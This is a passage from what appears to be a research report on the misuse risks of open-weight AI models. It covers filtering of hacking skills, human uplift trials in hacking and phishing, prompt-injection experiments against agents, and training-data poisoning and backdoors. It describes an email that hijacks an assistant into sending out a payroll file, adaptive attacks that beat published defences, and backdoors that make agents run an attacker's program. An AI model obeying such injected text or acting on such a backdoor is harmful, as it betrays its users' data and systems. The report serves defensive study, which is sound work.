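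The resulting models were weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both areas. They were slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI counted these results as a reason to release the weights.

The experiment assumes the safeguards will fail and measures the capabilities an attacker would then have. This doesn't make a model safer, but for an open-weight model it is much more informative than the refusal rate. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result was probably a reasonable upper estimate in 2025. That estimate can become outdated because fine-tuning methods and the software around models improve while the weights stay available. The baseline for comparison with other open-weight models also shifts, as it does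 in all judgements of marginal risk.

### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 that received much more of the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. As Moonshot increased this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both before the open-weight release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

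Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the filtering, using an unpublished in-house test. The test is based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The model is given the source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice with the software's defences switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores for comparison.

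| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering had a small effect at best. Without it, the extra training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's, and filtering prevented 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth. The released model also did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges.

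The test may have been too small to show any effect reliably. All four percentages exactly match a test of 21 tasks with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved just two fewer with filtering, a difference that chance could easily explain.

However, allowing three attempts makes any real difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. That reduction would be larger, but it still wouldn't stop an attacker who can try again.

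Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing the overall frontier, not to make the model bad at hacking, and said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without filtering. But because the test is private, outsiders can't check how hard the tasks were or whether the model had seen, in training, discussions of the flaws they involved.

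### Why filtering is harder for hacking than for biology

Some dangerous biological knowledge is in specialist documents, and a model trained without them can still be useful for most other work. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow how a program uses memory and work out why it crashed, and it needs the same skills to fix bugs. A filter can remove articles about exploits, but a model that programs well can work out a lot of what they contain.

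A stricter filter would also remove material that defenders need, such as bug reports that explain how a program can fail and security patches that show how to prevent it. A model trained on neither would probably write less secure code and be worse at reviewing other people's. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

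Computers also give quick feedback. A model that doesn't know a technique can make an attempt, read the error message and try something else, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In biology, checking an idea can require a laboratory, materials and days of skilled work. A well-funded group could also teach someone else's filtered model to hack by training it on practice tasks like those Zhipu used for GLM-5.3, without needing the documents filtered out of its training data.

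A better test of Moonshot's approach would use far more tasks and OpenAI's worst-case method. Researchers would fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered versions on hacking tasks, then measure how much training the filtered one needed to match the unfiltered one. If that training took only a few days of computing, filtering would delay a capable attacker very little, although it might still hold back people who use the model without fine-tuning it.

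## Trials with human participants

A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how much it would help a person, who may ask the wrong questions or be unable to follow the answers. For example, language models do well on biology benchmarks, but they didn't help novices in a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 participants, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet.

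In hacking, people with a model can do worse than a model alone. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour university hacking contest. The main obstacle was often that people gave the assistant poor instructions or left out information it needed. The best AI agent working alone on the same challenges would have come second overall, at a cost of $96.

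### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. Everyone attempts the same tasks within the same time limit. Researchers also record each person's experience, since a model could turn a beginner into a capable attacker without helping an expert.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model, then an hour on a similar one with it. Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. The design also makes the novices' improvement hard to interpret,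 because everyone used the model second and the novices may simply have benefited from an hour's practice. Llama 3 is now far behind current open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence about them.

### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a more rigorous trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading closed models as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

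The challenges included three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest chain, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. These estimates were generally not statistically significant.

The models may still have had an effect. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 20% completed the chain without a model and 38% with one. With these invented figures, the true uplift could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 37 points. Detecting an 18-point difference reliably would take about 100 novices in each group.

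Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with a model and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so it understates the speedup if models enable weaker novices to finish slowly.

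Half of the participants with a model had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up requests. A downloaded model with its refusals removed wouldn't slow people down this way, so the trial may understate what the same models could do without safeguards.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced hacking abilities, and that regulators require developers to report uplift. They advise companies to keep patching known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers. Evaluators, in their view, should concentrate on bottleneck tasks, agree on standard benchmarks, and routinely include studies of people using AI in their testing. They also propose a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity.

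### The same challenges with newer agents

Within a month of publishing the trial, RAND reported a follow-up that overturned the trial's practical conclusion. Researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

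In 2025, people struggled with the harder challenges for eight hours, even with a chatbot. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve them. No novices took part in the follow-up, but the person involved did so little that the conclusion is reasonable. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the follow-up used newer models and also let them act as agents.

GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in July, so a downloadable model could probably have solved RAND's challenges by then too.

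### Whether novices or experts gain more

The larger estimates for novices in RAND's trial are consistent with the results of an experiment on reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. The default model was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025). The help nearly doubled the rate at which novices understood the code, bringing them level with the experts. Experts gained little, and the model sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities.

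Results from a hacking contest called NeuroGrid suggest the opposite. The contest compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams, and experienced teams gained more from AI than less-skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest, calls it a controlled comparison. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

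Both results could be right if reading a model's explanation of code takes less skill than directing an agent. Tang and colleagues found that experts wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices often repeated vague requests. The experts' advantage should shrink as agents need less direction.

### Professional testers and AI agents

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten of these testers and several AI agents test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model to direct many others at once. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mix of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers scored ten hours of work,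 giving more points for serious flaws and technically difficult attacks.

| | Rank out of 15 | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| Ten professionals | 1st to 13th | 69 of 71 | About $60 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost about as much as a professional, although Lin and colleagues emphasise the cheaper version's $18 rate. At these rates, each valid report cost about $30 with GPT-5, $66 with the mixed models and $87 with a professional. These figures exclude the time needed to check false reports. In one false report, ARTEMIS described logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

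ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it. It did break into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. When the researchers gave it hints, it found all four of the missed flaws they tested, which suggests its main difficulty was noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

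The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the test doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have avoided detection. ARTEMIS used only models from 2025 or earlier, and closed models have since become much better at attacking simulated networks. Current agents would therefore probably rank higher than ARTEMIS did, though their rate of false reports may also be different.

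Lin and colleagues compared people against agents, so they didn't measure uplift. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Beyond Automation* by matching 40 participants into pairs with similar penetration testing experience and randomly giving one of each pair Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this model partly because it rarely interrupted the work with refusals. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical test network.

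| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The uplift was much larger than in RAND's trial, probably because participants had a newer model that could act as an agent and seldom refused. Still, the highest individual score came from someone without the model. Reviewers also rejected 26% of the findings from people who had the model, compared with about 19% from those who didn't.

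Human judgement still helped. Working alone, the same agent made 22 valid findings but never got into the internal network, because it kept working on a website that led nowhere. One participant whose agent got stuck at the same website told it to try another, and it got in from there. But the agent was run alone only once, using a fairly cheap model. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range without human guidance, so a stronger agent might not have needed a person here either.

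People with the model also tended to attack in similar ways. Twelve of the 13 who reached internal machines entered through the same application. Two of the three successful participants without the model used a gateway that nobody with the model managed to exploit. A defender who tests a network with one popular model could therefore miss routes that a person working without it would find.

### Phishing trials

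Phishing trials measure how many people an email deceives. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who expected targeted marketing. An AI agent searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used that information to write a personal message.

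Twelve percent of recipients clicked the link in a generic phishing email. The rate was 54% for both the email written by human experts and the fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could adjust. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for human and AI emails could differ by more than 25 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. A journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

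A later trial with about 7,700 people avoided both problems. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues compared generic and personalised emails written by humans and by AI. Personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing and cost about $0.03 each, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work. Human-written attacks still got the most clicks.

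Hoxhunt, a security company, found that AI phishing emails were 31% less effective than those of human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025, as SecurityWeek reports. Results differ across trials on whether AI has overtaken experts, perhaps because the trials used different models and experts. The finding that automated emails can deceive many people still holds with newer models, and their low cost matters more to a criminal than a small difference in click rates.

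None of this requires downloadable weights. Heiding and colleagues got past the closed models' safeguards with simple changes to their prompts, and the models never refused to research the targets. The researchers also tried the open-weight Llama 3.1 but sent none of its emails, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have worked as well.

### What the trials leave out

Ethical limits keep trials from following an attack to its end. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers, but the link led to an explanation of the study. Because of ethical concerns about even sending emails to the targets, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked people to rate how suspicious the emails looked. Neither study shows who would go on to enter a password, and the ratings don't show who would click either.

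Volunteers also stop when the session ends, but a criminal can keep trying for weeks. A one-day trial may therefore understate uplift, especially if a model mainly helps beginners get started and keep going, as RAND's results suggest.

Trials with people are slow, too. RAND's trial used models from August 2025 and came out nine months later. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials and describes emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks. In RAND's follow-up, reusing tasks to test a new agent cost less than $20. But if the agent can do everything itself, a trial that compares novices with experts no longer measures what limits an attacker. Money, access to a capable model and the ability to avoid detection may matter more.

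None of these trials compared people using an open-weight model with people using a closed one. Wan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with ordinary web searches, and Yu and colleagues compared one DeepSeek model with no model at all. A direct test would need three groups: one with search engines, one with a closed model and its normal safeguards, and one with an open-weight model whose refusals the researchers had removed. It would need about 360 people in each group, more than twice as many as RAND recruited in total, to reliably distinguish a 30% completion rate from a 40% one.

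## Experiments on prompt injection against AI agents

In the trials above, people used a model to attack someone else's system. Prompt injection instead lets an attacker misuse a model the victim already relies on. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not an account on the service or access to the model.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this kind of attack and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page could steer the assistant even if the person reading the page couldn't see them. The researchers also warned that an email assistant could spread such instructions from one inbox to the next, a year before the Morris II worm demonstrated it.

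### How an email can take over an assistant

In the earlier example, an assistant can read incoming mail, search private files and send mail. Its user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One is from a stranger, who asks an ordinary question about prices and then adds a paragraph addressed to automated assistants. In it, the stranger claims that company policy requires them to forward the latest payroll file to an outside auditor before summarising anything, and to leave this out of the summary.

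The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to choose what to write next. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them. If the model treats the stranger's paragraph as an instruction, it searches for the payroll file, sends it and then writes a normal-looking summary, all of which it has permission to do.

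CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as a new version of an old problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had a similar flaw, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. Programmers can stop a database from running data as a command by sending the two separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

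A rule such as "never follow instructions in an email" wouldn't work, because the user may ask the assistant to do what a manager asked for in her last email. Whether to follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the assistant has to judge this partly from text that the attacker wrote.

In the payroll theft, the assistant reads the instruction in outside mail, opens the private file, and sends it out. Removing any of these three abilities would stop this attack, but they are also the reasons people want such an assistant.

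### Two large competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke each rule at least once.

Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly to the agent. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. This is probably because developers had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users, and much less time training them to resist attacks hidden in data such as log files.

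Gray Swan then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one query per rule, the attacks broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten queries per rule, they broke nearly all the rules on most models. More capable models were not consistently safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder task. An attack generally had to cause a harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The user would see a plausible summary and miss the deadline.

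The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

One participant's template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so the injected text looked like a command from the system. The template's success on models from several companies suggests a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, rather than a mistake by one company.

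These rates are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. The participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker seldom has. But the rates also include many failed trial attempts, whereas a real attacker could practise first and send only the best one.

Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those in outside content. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection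 an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June.

Most published tests use simulated tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bounty, under way in November 2026, for attacks on production agents together with the software around them. The bounty's results should be a better guide to the products people use.

### Why a low success rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

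chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. The table applies this formula to success rates from Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

| Model | Weights | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 0.5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 1.0% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 1.3% | 73% |
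| Kimi K2 | Open | 4.8% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 8.5% | More than 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, however often they tried. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show the same effect. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

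The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger to a single well-protected agent. But an attacker can also send the same email to many organisations. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 emails would hijack 100 agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The harm from a single success also varies. CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. One of the tasks that often succeeded was downloading and running a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

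### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can study the defence and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The main automated method for prompt injection was a search in which a language model proposed variations of an attack, the researchers scored the results, and the best variations became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people.

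| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and instructs the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors look for attacks | Above 90% |
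| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the new attacks presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against these attacks, because the model treats the malicious action as part of that request.

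The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, and they gave the search the detectors' confidence scores, which outsiders often can't see. The results show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but even a beatable detector may stop unsophisticated attacks.

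CAISI had found the same problem with the training inside a leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack hijacked the model 11% of the time, but new attacks that experts from CAISI and AISI designed for it raised the rate to 81%. The experts developed these attacks in a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

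Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how well it prepares a model for a new one.

Training a model to resist prompt injection inconveniences users little in everyday use, but detectors can block legitimate messages. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails a day, five of them malicious, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 100 harmless messages every day to catch at most five attacks. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce this work but let more attacks through.

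### Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

None of the 12 defences restricts the agent's permissions. A company can restrict them with ordinary software that checks each action before it happens, regardless of the model's output. The software could let the email assistant write only to colleagues. The stranger's message might still hijack the model, but the payroll file would stay inside the company.

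A system called Progent applies such limits. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. An adaptive attacker could probably succeed more than 1% of the time, but would have to cause harm using only permitted actions.

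Permissions matter even more when several agents work together, because a hijacked agent can pass instructions to others that have more access. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a system of six agents. Written rules in the agents' instructions were not enough, and attacks through tool output succeeded 43% of the time. The overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with four additional defences: signed messages between agents, cleaning of inputs and outputs, monitoring for unusual messages, and separate permissions for each agent's role. In these tests, the separate permissions completely stopped agents from gaining access beyond their role.

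Tight permissions limit what an agent can do. An assistant that can write only to colleagues can't answer customers, and a list of approved customers needs updating whenever a new one gets in touch. Tight permissions work much better for an agent with a narrow, repetitive job than for a general assistant.

Human approval keeps more of the agent's usefulness but takes up the user's time. The software pauses before a risky action, such as sending a file outside the company, and asks the user to confirm. This works well for rare actions. But if a user approves 30 actions a day and one in 1,000 is malicious, a bad request will appear about once a month among hundreds of harmless ones, and the user may by then be approving requests without reading them. Checking the agent's logs afterwards is also difficult. Dziemian and colleagues note that they can be too long and complex for people to inspect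 properly.

A more fundamental defence is to stop outside content from deciding which actions the agent takes. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) designed a system called CaMeL for this purpose in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
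2. A reading model extracts information from the outside content, such as a date or a price. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks whether the rules allow that information to go to that destination.

If the user asked for a summary of the morning's messages, the program would fetch the emails, have the reading model summarise them and show the result. It contains no step that searches the private files or sends mail, and nothing in the stranger's email can add one. The email could still make the summary false. If the user had asked the assistant to forward a quoted price to a colleague, an attacker could change the price.

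An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is fairly small, but CaMeL also uses more computing, and somebody has to write the rules. It is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever my manager asked in her last email", because the steps depend on text the planning model can't see.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design of this kind may keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable. This seems a sounder basis for a high-risk assistant than a low attack success rate on a benchmark, because the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising every new attack.

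### What attackers gain from downloaded weights

Someone with a model's weights can calculate how changing each token of an attack would affect the model's answer, then repeatedly make the most promising changes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used this method to find strings of text that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests. The strings often looked like gibberish, and some also worked on models whose weights were not public, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

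Those attacks were jailbreaks, but the same calculation can produce text for prompt injection. It is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard version takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to compute 20 tokens. They found such methods still unreliable in 2025 and generally recommended searching directly for wording that works, which doesn't require the weights.

Attacks on weaker models also transfer poorly to the most robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who wants one email to work on many agents may therefore do better to practise on a robust closed model,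 where the provider has a chance to notice.

Downloaded weights are more useful against a victim who runs the same model. The attacker can copy the victim's likely set-up, test thousands of emails in private, and send only the one that works most reliably. The victim then sees a single message instead of a long series of failed attempts. If a company fine-tunes its model, the attacker's copy matches it less closely, but fine-tuning could also weaken the model's resistance to prompt injection.

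A model's resistance to prompt injection depends on more than whether its weights are public. In the competition, the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to hijack than any open-weight model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that developers can make considerable progress between versions.

A closed model's outer defences also help against hijacking. In the graphical interface tests of Opus 4.6, extra safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that hosts an open-weight model has to add such defences itself.

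One possible advantage of hosting a model is that the host can examine its full reasoning and internal activity, which companies that sell closed models usually don't show customers. Dziemian and colleagues regard it as an open question whether this would expose hijackings that leave no sign in the final answer.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running leading US models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

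The September 2025 announcement presents the results as proof of American dominance in AI. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The difference is still large enough to matter to a company choosing a model for an email agent. The result concerns one developer's models, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models in general.

By July 2026, at least one open-weight model was much harder to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office by hiding attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. It used separate practice cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, malicious task and hiding place. CAISI reports that none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

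That result alone would have been weak evidence because adaptive attacks often succeed where known ones fail, so CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 generally withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the closed US models. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, with five runs, so the ranking could differ in other situations.

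CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers without adding any safeguards, as a company might if it downloaded the weights. The comparison is realistic for such a company, but it doesn't show how much of the closed models' advantage comes from the models themselves. To find out, CAISI would have to test both kinds of model with the same safeguards, and again with none.

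## Poisoned data, backdoors, unsafe model files and stolen weights

Prompt injection works through the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. Attackers can also target the model itself by planting text in its training data, editing its weights, hiding a program in the file that stores the weights, taking over the server that runs the model, or copying a model that its developer meant to keep private.

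### Poisoned training data

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant or agent from a much smaller set of examples, which the developer has usually checked. An outsider can poison pretraining more easily, because anyone can put text on the web.

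Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is a huge amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

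The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

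A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives post-training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Kimi K3 also has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model trained in the study, so the figure of 250 may not hold for today's leading models.

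Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, one that would make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to train them as agents that work at a command line.

One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of the test prompts. The other trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests without the attacker's help. By the same measure, this trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter agent, 51.9% for the middle-sized one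 and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on standard tests.

This attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string in a single training run. The agent then ran the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts.

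An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would be included. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. Software that extracts the text of a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed a typical set of quality filters. The product of these rates is 0.13%, the estimated share of all pages where a posted comment would reach the training data.

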